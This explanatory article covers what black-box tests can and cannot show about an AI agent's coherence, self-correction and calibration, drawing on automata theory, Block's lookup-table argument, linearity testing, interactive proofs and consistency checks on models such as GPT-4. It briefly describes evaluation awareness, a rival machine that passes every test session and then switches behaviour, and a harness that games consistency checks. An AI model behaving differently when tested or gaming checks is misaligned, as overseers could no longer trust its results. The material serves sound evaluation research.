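# Testing an artificial agent's coherence, self-correction and calibration from the outside: what behavioural tests can and cannot show about its internal states

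## What does it mean to test an agent's coherence and self-correction from the outside?

A behavioural test of an AI system uses only the inputs a tester gives the system and the outputs it returns. Researchers, companies and regulators use such tests to judge systems whose internal workings they cannot examine. They may want to know whether a system's answers agree with one another (coherence), whether it finds and repairs its own errors (self-correction), or whether the confidence it states matches how often it is right (calibration). No single test settles any of these questions, because each checks only one necessary sign of a property on a limited set of inputs. Testers therefore usually run a battery of tests and interpret the results together.

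Most of the systems now being tested run on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the network on large bodies of text by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers. Each run of the network produces many intermediate numbers called activations. These are part of the system's internal state, which is whatever inside the system determines, together with the input, what it outputs next.

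On its own, a language model only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. A programmer turns a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, stores notes from earlier steps and feeds each result back to the model, often over many steps. An outside tester therefore tests the model and the harness together. This matters particularly for self-correction, because the checking may happen in the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues note that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

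An outside tester sees the agent's text and actions, such as which tools it called, which files it changed and what it bought. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights and activations, and grey-box access lies in between. They class token probabilities as grey-box, though some companies provide them to any paying customer. This has become less common. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and that their availability for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 depends on the configuration. Without token probabilities, a tester who wants a probability has to ask the system to state one, or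 repeat the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

### Coherent, self-correcting, calibrated: one does not imply another

A small quiz is enough to distinguish the properties. It has ten statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", and seven of them are true.

Coherence is agreement among a system's answers, choices and actions, whether or not they are true or good. For example, a system might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that Canberra is not, and that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. These answers are consistent with one another, but they are all false. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, draw the same distinction for questions that have no correct answer to score against, such as what a policy is worth. They checked whether models' answers followed predictions from economic theory, such as that demand falls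 as the price rises, and they stress that passing shows coherence rather than correctness.

Now suppose a user replies that the Sydney answer is wrong, and the system switches to Canberra. It has corrected itself, but only after someone pointed out the error. Self-correction without such outside feedback is called intrinsic, and it is much harder to get. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own answer. In one example, the model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when the user wrote it, but not when it appeared in the model's own output. Across 14 open-source models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the error was in their own text. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the same models corrected the same errors in the user's message.

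A system can be perfectly calibrated and still contradict itself on every item. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose a tester asks whether each of ten quiz statements is true, and the system gives a probability of 0.7 every time. Seven are true, so the calibration is perfect. The tester then asks whether each statement is false. The system gives 0.6 for five statements, three of which are false, and 0 for the other five, none of which is false, so the calibration is perfect again. The probabilities of "true" and "false" should add up to 1 for each statement, but they add up to 1.3 for the first five and 0.7 for the rest. A calibration score does not show this because it averages over groups of items.

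*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a system puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the chance that it isn't at 0.6. Acting on both numbers can guarantee a loss. Someone who did so would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is supported and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it isn't. They would spend $1.30 and get back $1 whether or not the claim is supported.

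The quiz also shows why we need a second measure besides calibration. A system that answers 0.7 to everything doesn't help its user pick out the three false statements. Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and this system has none.

In real agents too, a good result on one property seems to be a poor guide to the others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, five times on each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Agents' consistency in repeating a success on the same task improved far less, and discrimination improved on only one of the two sets of tasks.

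### Three claims a tester might make

A consistency check compares outputs that logic or the task requires to agree. Suppose a tester asks an agent whether each of 200 statements is true and, some questions later, whether it is false, and finds no contradiction. The tester could draw conclusions of very different strength from this result.

The most modest claim is that the agent behaved coherently on these 200 pairs. This claim covers only past behaviour and requires little more than accurate scoring, but even the scoring can be wrong. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tasks in one of their two benchmarks, a simulation of airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents looked much better calibrated on the clean tasks.

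A buyer or a regulator cares more about inputs that nobody has tried yet. To predict that the agent will behave well on those, they must assume that the tested inputs resemble the later ones in the ways that matter, and that the agent treats a test like any other input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe several ways this prediction can fail. Test questions can leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Developers may update a model after the test, so the result describes a system that no longer runs. Some models also behave differently in contexts that look like a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

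The strongest claim a tester might make is about an internal state: that the agent holds a single estimate of how likely each statement is and derives both answers from it. This claim also requires assuming that no other internal process could plausibly have produced the same outputs, and alternatives are easy to think of. For example, the harness might log earlier answers and reverse them when a question is negated, which would make the answers consistent even if the model had no stable estimate. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that two networks may give the same output for every input but compute it differently. In such cases, even consistent answers to every possible input would not settle the claim about the internal state, though how far this limit extends is a theoretical question.

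Psychologists faced this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model, because they cannot verify a personality trait directly either. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal assessments of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, began with psychological tests of traits that cannot be verified directly. Predictive validity is narrower. It is how well a test forecasts later performance, and it roughly corresponds to the claim about new inputs. A test can have high predictive validity without identifying the inner cause of the performance.

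Failures also need careful interpretation. A child may fail a test of understanding other people's beliefs only because the wording is confusing, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model's score can similarly depend on the prompt format or the form in which it has to answer. Neither a pass nor a failure proves anything by itself, but a tester can ask how strongly each result should count.

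### How much one result is worth

Suppose 90% of coherent systems and 50% of incoherent systems pass a consistency check. A test's power is the probability that a system lacking the property it tests for will fail, so this check has a power of 50%.

The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the system has the property than if it lacks it. For a pass it is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. For a failure it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. These ratios act on the odds, meaning the probability that the system is coherent divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of coherence by 1.8, and a failure divides them by 5. What this does to the probability depends on where the tester began:

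| Probability of coherence before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | 88% | 44% |

This lopsidedness is typical of easy tests. Even if every coherent system passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is coherent by at most 1 / (1 − power), where power is the share of incoherent systems the test catches. With a power of 50%, the limit is 2. A pass can multiply the odds by 20 only if the test catches at least 95% of incoherent systems.

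To make a failure stronger evidence, testers instead have to reduce the share of coherent systems that fail by accident. If clearer wording cuts that share from 10% to 1%, a failure divides the odds that a system is coherent by 50 instead of 5. A pass still has nearly the same effect, multiplying those odds by 1.98 instead of 1.8.

The 90% and 50% figures are the weak point, because measuring them would take a collection of systems already known to be coherent or incoherent, which testers seldom have. Coherence also comes in degrees, so testers have to choose a cut-off. Li and colleagues conclude that Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, is not coherent, although the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. A tester with a more lenient cut-off might have judged it coherent.

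The figures also depend on which of the three claims is being tested. The 50% above applies to systems that contradict themselves often enough for the check to catch half of them. Suppose the question is instead whether the agent holds a single inner estimate or a log with a rule for negations. If both produce the same answers, both pass equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. Running more tests helps only if each adds information the others did not.

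### Why testers stay outside, and what "probe" means

Testers usually aren't allowed to look inside the agent. The most capable models are mostly closed products, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies limit access. Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or information that helps attackers, and token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Supervising the access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could address most of these problems. Time is short even for black-box work. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute,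 had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even with permission to examine a model's internals, researchers would need substantial resources to study them and would find them hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, and that most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced a single token, while the behaviour of interest may span thousands. Even an explanation that withstands testing may cover only one of several mechanisms involved.

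The word "probe" causes confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Many say they "probe" a model when they only ask it pointed questions, which is a behavioural test. Others use "probe" for a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Li and colleagues use both senses within a single paragraph of their literature review. The classifier is better called an activation probe, and building one requires access to the model's internals. A researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from those activations alone. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the label.

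In one story, someone moves Maxi's chocolate to another cupboard while Maxi is away. A behavioural test asks the model where Maxi will look. An activation probe tries to read from the model's activations where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. The probe's evidence bears more directly on the claim about an internal state, but it isn't proof. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the answer off the model. They also caution that the information a probe extracts may play no part in what the model does. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For language models acting as agents, they found hardly any evidence from probes or from such interventions, so for now nearly everything known about an agent's coherence and self-correction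 comes from its behaviour.

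## What can inputs and outputs reveal in principle?

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. His imaginary machines are tiny compared with a language model, which makes exact answers possible, but the limits he found also apply to large systems.

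Moore studied finite-state machines, which have a finite number of states and are in exactly one of them at any moment. The current state determines the machine's output, and the current state and input together determine its next state. An agent running on a computer also fits this definition if its state includes the model's weights, the conversation so far, the harness's notes and the numbers that drive its random choices. Such an agent has far too many states to list.

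Suppose the experimenter knows both rules but not which state the machine started in. Sometimes this is easy to find out. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) draw a machine with three states, s, p and q, whose outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The input *a* moves it from s to p, from p to q, and from q back to s. The experimenter reads the output, enters *a*, and reads the output again. The two readings are 00 if the machine started in s, 01 if it started in p, and 10 if it started in q.

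### A starting state that no experiment can identify

Moore showed that the search can also fail, even for a machine whose rules are fully known. Here is a machine with four states and two inputs, x and y, for which it does:

| State | Output | Next state after x | Next state after y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

If the experimenter has narrowed the possibilities to two states, they need at most one input to tell them apart. State D can be identified without any input, because only D has the output 1. Entering x changes the output to 1 from A or C but leaves it at 0 from B, so x separates B from both A and C. Entering y separates A from C.

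With all four states still possible, the experimenter has to choose a first input, and either choice destroys evidence about the starting state. Entering x sends both A and C to D. The outputs are 0 and then 1 in both cases, and because the machine is now in D either way, no later input can reveal which state it started in. Entering y does the same to A and B by sending both to C. So if the machine started in A, no sequence of inputs can prove that it did.

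The experimenter here loses only knowledge of the machine's past and always learns its current state. After a single input x, the outputs 01 mean that the machine is now in D, 00 that it is in A, and 10 that it is in B.

The experimenter can avoid this problem with a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, by entering x into one copy and y into the other. The new outputs are 1 and 0 if both started in A, 0 and 0 if they started in B, and 1 and 1 if they started in C. Testers of language models can often do this, because they can send the same conversation twice with different endings. They can't do it once an agent has sent an email or written to a memory they can't restore, so running one test may prevent them from running another.

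### Every finite experiment has a rival explanation

Testers of real systems don't know the rules either. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have produced the same results but would behave differently in other experiments.

The rival is easy to build. Suppose a tester has examined the four-state machine in many sessions, none longer than 100 inputs. The rival follows the same table but also counts inputs, and it reverses its outputs only from the 101st input onwards, so it passes all of the tester's sessions. It needs one state for each combination of a letter and a count from 0 to 101, which makes 4 × 102 = 408 states.

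Imitating four states with 408 different values takes only nine bits of memory, and ordinary software counts inputs and reads clocks all the time. A rival of this kind would not be unusual, so how rare a trigger a test battery can be expected to catch is a practical question.

Some machines differ internally but would be indistinguishable even in an endless experiment. Doubling the three-state ring gives a six-state ring with the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Its outputs will always match those of the original, although its state also records whether the current three-step lap is odd or even. Calude and colleagues give a less obvious pair of ten-state machines that behave identically, although neither can reproduce the other's transitions step by step.

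They also prove that merging all the states that no experiment can separate gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Inputs and outputs can establish no more than this machine. A tester who has worked out the three-state ring perfectly still can't tell whether the sealed box keeps track of laps. Inferring preferences from choices has a similar limit, since different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice.

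### What a limit on the number of states buys

The counting rival needs 408 states. If the tester has good reason to believe that the machine has at most four, they can rule out this rival, and a finite set of tests can show with certainty whether the machine behaves as intended. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed how to construct these tests. The tester needs a table of the intended behaviour, a reliable way to reset the machine to a known state, and an upper limit on its number of states.

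For the machine above, suppose that a reset returns it to D. The tester has to visit every state, try both inputs there, and check which state the machine has reached:

- The shortest ways to reach the states are no input for D, x for B, xx for A and xy for C.
- From each of these states, the tester enters x in some sessions and y in others, which covers all eight transitions.
- To identify the state reached, the tester enters x in one session and y in another, since these two inputs together separate all four states.

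Many of the resulting sessions are the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester drops them. Ten remain: yx, yy and the eight four-input sequences that start with x. They contain 36 inputs in total. Any deterministic machine with at most four states that gives the right outputs in these ten sessions will give the right outputs in every session, however long. The sessions produce four distinct patterns of response, so the machine must have exactly four states. The remaining checks confirm that each transition leads to the right state.

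The price rises steeply if the machine might have more states than the table. For every extra state, the tester has to insert one more input between arriving at a state and checking it, and has to try every possible input there. With two inputs, each extra state doubles the number of sessions:

| Extra states allowed | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 |

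A test that allowed for 408 states, enough to catch the counting rival, would take a 123-digit number of sessions, even though the rival's trick needs only nine bits of memory and the machine has only two buttons. A language model accepts tens of thousands of different tokens, and each extra state the test allowed for would multiply the number of sessions by the number of tokens.

So nobody can test an agent completely in this way. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the certainty comes from the limit on the number of states. By Moore's result, no finite amount of testing can establish that limit, so the tester has to get it from somewhere else, such as the hardware or the people who built the machine.

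### Mapping an agent without learning it completely

A tester can use even an incomplete model of an agent's states to decide where to look. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AGENTEVAL, a program that tests customer-service agents through the chat window alone. It can only start a new session, or send a message and read the reply. It has no access to the agent's tool calls or databases.

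AGENTEVAL holds exploratory conversations with the agent. A language model then labels each reply with the activity it represents, such as asking for confirmation, so that differently worded replies with the same function get the same label. The program draws an arrow from one activity to another whenever the second directly followed the first in some conversation, and records what the user did in between. For a simulated airline agent, this gave a graph of 46 activities and 54 transitions.

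The graph shows where the agent should check something before continuing, and which messages lead there. In one conversation, the agent looked up a booking, found that the customer could cancel it, and asked whether to go ahead. A test can replay the conversation up to some point and then change one step, for instance by typing "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. The replay matters because, as Moore's machines show, the same message can have a different effect in a different state, so a tester who sends only single messages will miss most of the agent's behaviour.

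Lin and colleagues scored the program against an auditor that could read the agents' source code. Across four agents, the tests based on successful conversations covered 72–95% of the documented behaviours. The tests aimed at checks covered about 39–46 distinct checks per agent. Tests that a language model wrote from the same conversations without the graph covered between 0.6 and 9.6 fewer checks.

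These are good results for a tester with so little access, but the graph is much weaker than the tables above. Two replies with the same label may come from different states. An agent may ask for confirmation in the same words whether or not it has verified the caller's identity. Lin and colleagues aim to test effectively within a budget, not to learn the agent exhaustively. They also note that a fault is detectable only if it shows up in the conversation. If an agent cancels a second booking without mentioning it, the tester can't tell from the text.

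### The same conversation from a lookup table

The doubled ring differs from the original only in some useless bookkeeping. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that differs much more from what it imitates. It can converse like an intelligent person for an hour just by searching a list.

Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine looks for recordings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster",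 because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block claims only that some ways of producing the right outputs don't count as intelligent, not that a mind must work like a human one. In another of the paper's examples, Martians process information quite differently from people, and Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. To illustrate a process that doesn't count, Block describes a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Similarly, an agent harness that forwards hard questions to a stronger system would pass tests of reasoning that its own model might fail.

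Block argues that the table works as a counterexample even if it could never exist, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, the table for a one-hour conversation would have to cover 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

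That reply seems right as far as definitions go, but a tester wants to know what is inside an actual system, and physical limits are relevant to that. *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014) works out how long a conversation such a table could sustain, given how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals travel. According to Shieber's 2015 summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, the limit is a few seconds at most.

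The same reasoning applies to a language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can't contain 10^1500 conversations. If it responds sensibly to long and varied questioning, it must be computing its replies in some more compact way. Like the earlier argument from the number of states, this conclusion about the model's internals depends on a physical limit as well as on behaviour. It rules out a complete table but leaves open which of many possible computations the model performs. Block suggests a more realistic alternative that combines a smaller set of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. A model that has memorised many common test questions and copes fairly well with the rest would look much the same from outside.

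Philosophers still disagree about Block's verdict on the table itself. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that someone could generate the table automatically from a program that models a human mind. The table would then be an optimised version of that program, and it is less clear why it should lose whatever intelligence the program had. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument for a different reason, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. McDermott also notes that the argument requires the length of the test to be fixed in advance and the judges not to compare notes, since the same table governs all their conversations. Testers could therefore easily improve a battery by varying the length of sessions unpredictably and looking at all the transcripts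 together.

Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a conversation can reveal something about the process that produces it if we accept statistical proof instead of logical proof. This is a reasonable standard for a tester, but using it requires saying exactly what a pass rules out and with what probability. Nobody can do this precisely for conversations, though it is possible for some mathematical functions.

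### Random checks that come close to certainty

In 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test a program that computes a mathematical function without knowing any correct answers. Their simplest case concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Adding two strings means adding them position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y. For example, the function that adds the first and third bits of its input is linear. It gives 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for their sum, 101, and 1 + 1 = 0 as required.

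In each round, the test picks x and y at random, gets f(x), f(y) and f(x + y) from the program, and checks whether the first two add up to the third. Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved in the mid-1990s that if f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of all inputs, it passes a round with a probability of at most 90%.

The proof is short. Give every linear function g a score, which is the share of inputs on which f agrees with g minus the share on which it disagrees. Two facts from Fourier analysis are needed:

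- The squares of all these scores add up to 1.
- The probability that f passes a round is 1/2 plus half the sum of the cubes of the scores.

The cube of a score is at most its square times the largest score. Since the squares add up to 1, the cubes add up to no more than the largest score. If f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, the largest score is at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The probability of passing is then at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

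With fresh random choices in each round, f passes all 29 rounds with a probability of at most 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. This takes 87 questions regardless of n, even for 1,000-bit strings, which have 2^1000 possible inputs. In the terms of the earlier example about coherent systems, the test has a power above 95% against every function that is at least 10% away from linear, and every linear function passes.

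Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to repair a program that is mostly right. Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on all but a share ε of inputs, and a tester needs g(x) for a particular x. f(x) may be wrong, since x may be one of the bad inputs. The tester can instead pick a random string r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). If both answers are right, this equals g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x). Since r is random, x + r is random too, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

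With ε = 10%, one attempt fails at most 20% of the time. Repeating it with new random strings and taking the majority answer brings the error below 1.2% after 11 attempts and below 0.1% after 21. This holds for every x, including inputs on which the program always fails. Computer scientists call the method self-correcting, but all the correction happens outside the program, so it has little to do with a model detecting its own mistake.

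Passing the test shows that f is close to some linear function, but not necessarily the right one. A program that returns 0 for every input is linear and passes every round. To check whether the function is the right one, the tester needs outside knowledge, but n known answers are enough because a linear function is fully determined by its values on the n strings that contain a single 1.

The guarantee also requires f to be a fixed function, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on what came before. A program that keeps a record of the conversation can answer the first two questions of each round arbitrarily and the third with the sum of those two answers. It will pass all 29 rounds (unless a question comes up twice), although its answers don't come from a linear function. The harness that logs its answers and reverses them for negated questions is a program of this kind. Testers can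 guard against such programs by asking each question in a separate session and shuffling the order, as long as the system keeps no memory between sessions.

Similar guarantees are hard to get from consistency checks on language models, because the linearity test depends on algebra. Every input x can be checked with every other input, so a large set of errors will conflict with correct answers somewhere. A statement and its negation form an isolated pair, so a system can be consistently wrong about one pair without any other pair exposing the error. The self-corrector has no obvious counterpart either, since nobody knows how to split "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" into two random questions whose answers settle it.

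### Proofs that work against an adaptive opponent

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, don't need the program being tested to be a fixed function. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, a fast program that makes random choices, that a claim is true. The prover may remember everything and adapt its answers. An honest prover must always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may be able to convince it of a false one except with a small probability (soundness).

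Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, explain this with a puzzle about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. The prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling would take far too long, so the verifier picks one of the graphs by a secret coin flip, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If one is only a relabelling of the other, the shuffled version matches both equally well, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

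The prover cannot reliably cheat, however clever it is, because the verifier's coin flips are secret. But the verifier learns only that the graphs differ, not how the prover told them apart. A prover that looked up its answers in a giant table would have been just as convincing.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to neural networks. Users can't judge from a high average benchmark score whether to trust a particular answer. They therefore train what they call a Self-Proving model, which gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove mathematically that it is sound.

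Their experiment concerns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 6 for 12 and 18. A standard way to prove such an answer is to show that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 18 − 12. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 6. A small network trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time but offered no proofs. Amit and colleagues then trained networks on records of successful proofs:

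| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Records of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Records of proofs, then practice with the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Records of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Being able to answer and being able to prove the answer are evidently separate skills, and the second took special training.

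Gozon and Tian show how the proofs guarantee a minimum share of right answers. Let δ be the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and suppose the verifier rejects the model's proof on a share ε of inputs. Every accepted answer is either right or wrongly accepted, so the share accepted, 1 − ε, is at most the share of right answers plus δ. At least 1 − ε − δ of the answers must be right. The check for common divisors involves no chance, so δ is 0, and because the network proved 96% of its answers, at least 96% were right. The true figure was 98.6%, since the network failed to prove some of its right answers.

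A user of such a model doesn't have to assume that later inputs will resemble the tested ones, because the verifier checks every new answer. If the model changes after an update or behaves differently outside tests, it may prove fewer answers, but the verifier will still reject the wrong ones. These checks don't support the claim about internal states, because a sound verifier accepts a correct answer with a valid proof from any source.

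The main obstacle is defining exactly what counts as a right answer. Gozon and Tian mention questions such as what to say to one's professor, which have no agreed formal version. In theory, a very wide range of claims can be proved, because every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof. But the general method for constructing these proofs turns claims into polynomials, which look nothing like the text that language models learn from.

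Many tasks also depend on a source outside the computation, such as human judgement or information on the web, which computer scientists call an oracle. Earlier single-prover proofs don't directly work with oracles. One alternative is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, but this assumes that the two are equally able and that one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead constructs proofs with a single prover. These are "doubly efficient", meaning that the prover does little more work than the task itself requires and the verifier does much less.

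These proofs cover two situations. In one, the result of the task stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. This would help because a verifier can check a random sample of the answers. A prover that falsified many would probably get caught, and one that falsified only a few would not change the result. In the other situation, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Such functions are closely related to the linear ones above, and a few random questions can also test and repair them. Many questions that people ask agents fit neither situation, especially when the result depends on a single human judgement.

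For ordinary questions, a second language model could act as the verifier. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried this on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The prover broke its argument into small claims, and the verifier challenged the one that looked weakest until it accepted or rejected the answer. The verifier accepted an unrevised answer to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right, about 30 percentage points more than for the remaining questions.

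That helps in deciding which answers to trust, but it was measured on one set of questions and carries no guarantee. Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness doesn't carry over, because the verifier may miss a flaw or reject a good argument. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, accepted answers from some weaker pairs of models were right no more often than rejected ones, and sometimes less often.

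## How can contradictions expose errors when there is no answer key?

A tester can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer to any question. Suppose a system says in one session that Canberra is the capital of Australia and names a different city in another. At least one of these answers must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

Contradictions also set a minimum on the number of errors. Suppose the earlier check, which asked about each of 200 statements twice, had found 30 contradictions instead of none. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 400 answers are wrong. The answers in each of the other 170 pairs are either both right or both wrong, so the total number of errors could be anywhere from 30 to 370.

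Software testers have long used this idea on programs whose correct output nobody knows. In a 1998 technical report, the computer scientists Tsong Chen, Shing Cheung and Shiu Ming Yiu called it metamorphic testing. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can run a program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, because the two results must be equal. A rule like this, which links the correct outputs for several inputs, is a metamorphic relation. The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also uses one. On language models, researchers mainly use these:

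| Relation | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in two wordings | The answers are the same |
| Negation | The probability that an event happens, and that it doesn't | They add up to 1 |
| Symmetry | Whether Ann is Bob's cousin, and whether Bob is Ann's | The answers are the same |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100 m world record in 2028 and in 2032 | The later time is no slower |
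| Conditional probability | The probability of A, of B if A happens, and of both | The first two multiply to give the third |

### Testing systems that people cannot grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such relations to test systems that are better than their testers, or whose answers nobody can check yet. One test case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People don't know the right rating for most positions, but they can tell when two positions should have the same rating. For instance, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who should win.

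Across 200,000 random boards of this kind, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Fluri and colleagues also compared the ratings before and after Leela's recommended move in 400,000 positions from a database of games, and found a difference of more than 0.5 in 0.03% of cases. In one of these, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% before the recommended move, which was a blunder, and at zero afterwards.

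Large failures were rare among randomly sampled boards, but a search program that kept modifying boards to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many.

Forecasts are hard to grade for a different reason, which is that the events haven't happened yet. Fluri and colleagues scored the forecasts of two OpenAI models from 0 (consistent) to 1 and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation:

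| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last check, Bayes' rule, requires P(A if B) × P(B) to equal P(B if A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen together. GPT-4 seems to have improved least here, but the rows aren't directly comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. When the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words, they found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

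Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This check is only as sound as the legal norm behind it, that more crimes should never help a suspect. The researchers think the rate was low because the model saw only a few facts about each suspect, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. The model could apply such a rule consistently even if the rule were bad law.

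### Measuring a contradiction by betting on it

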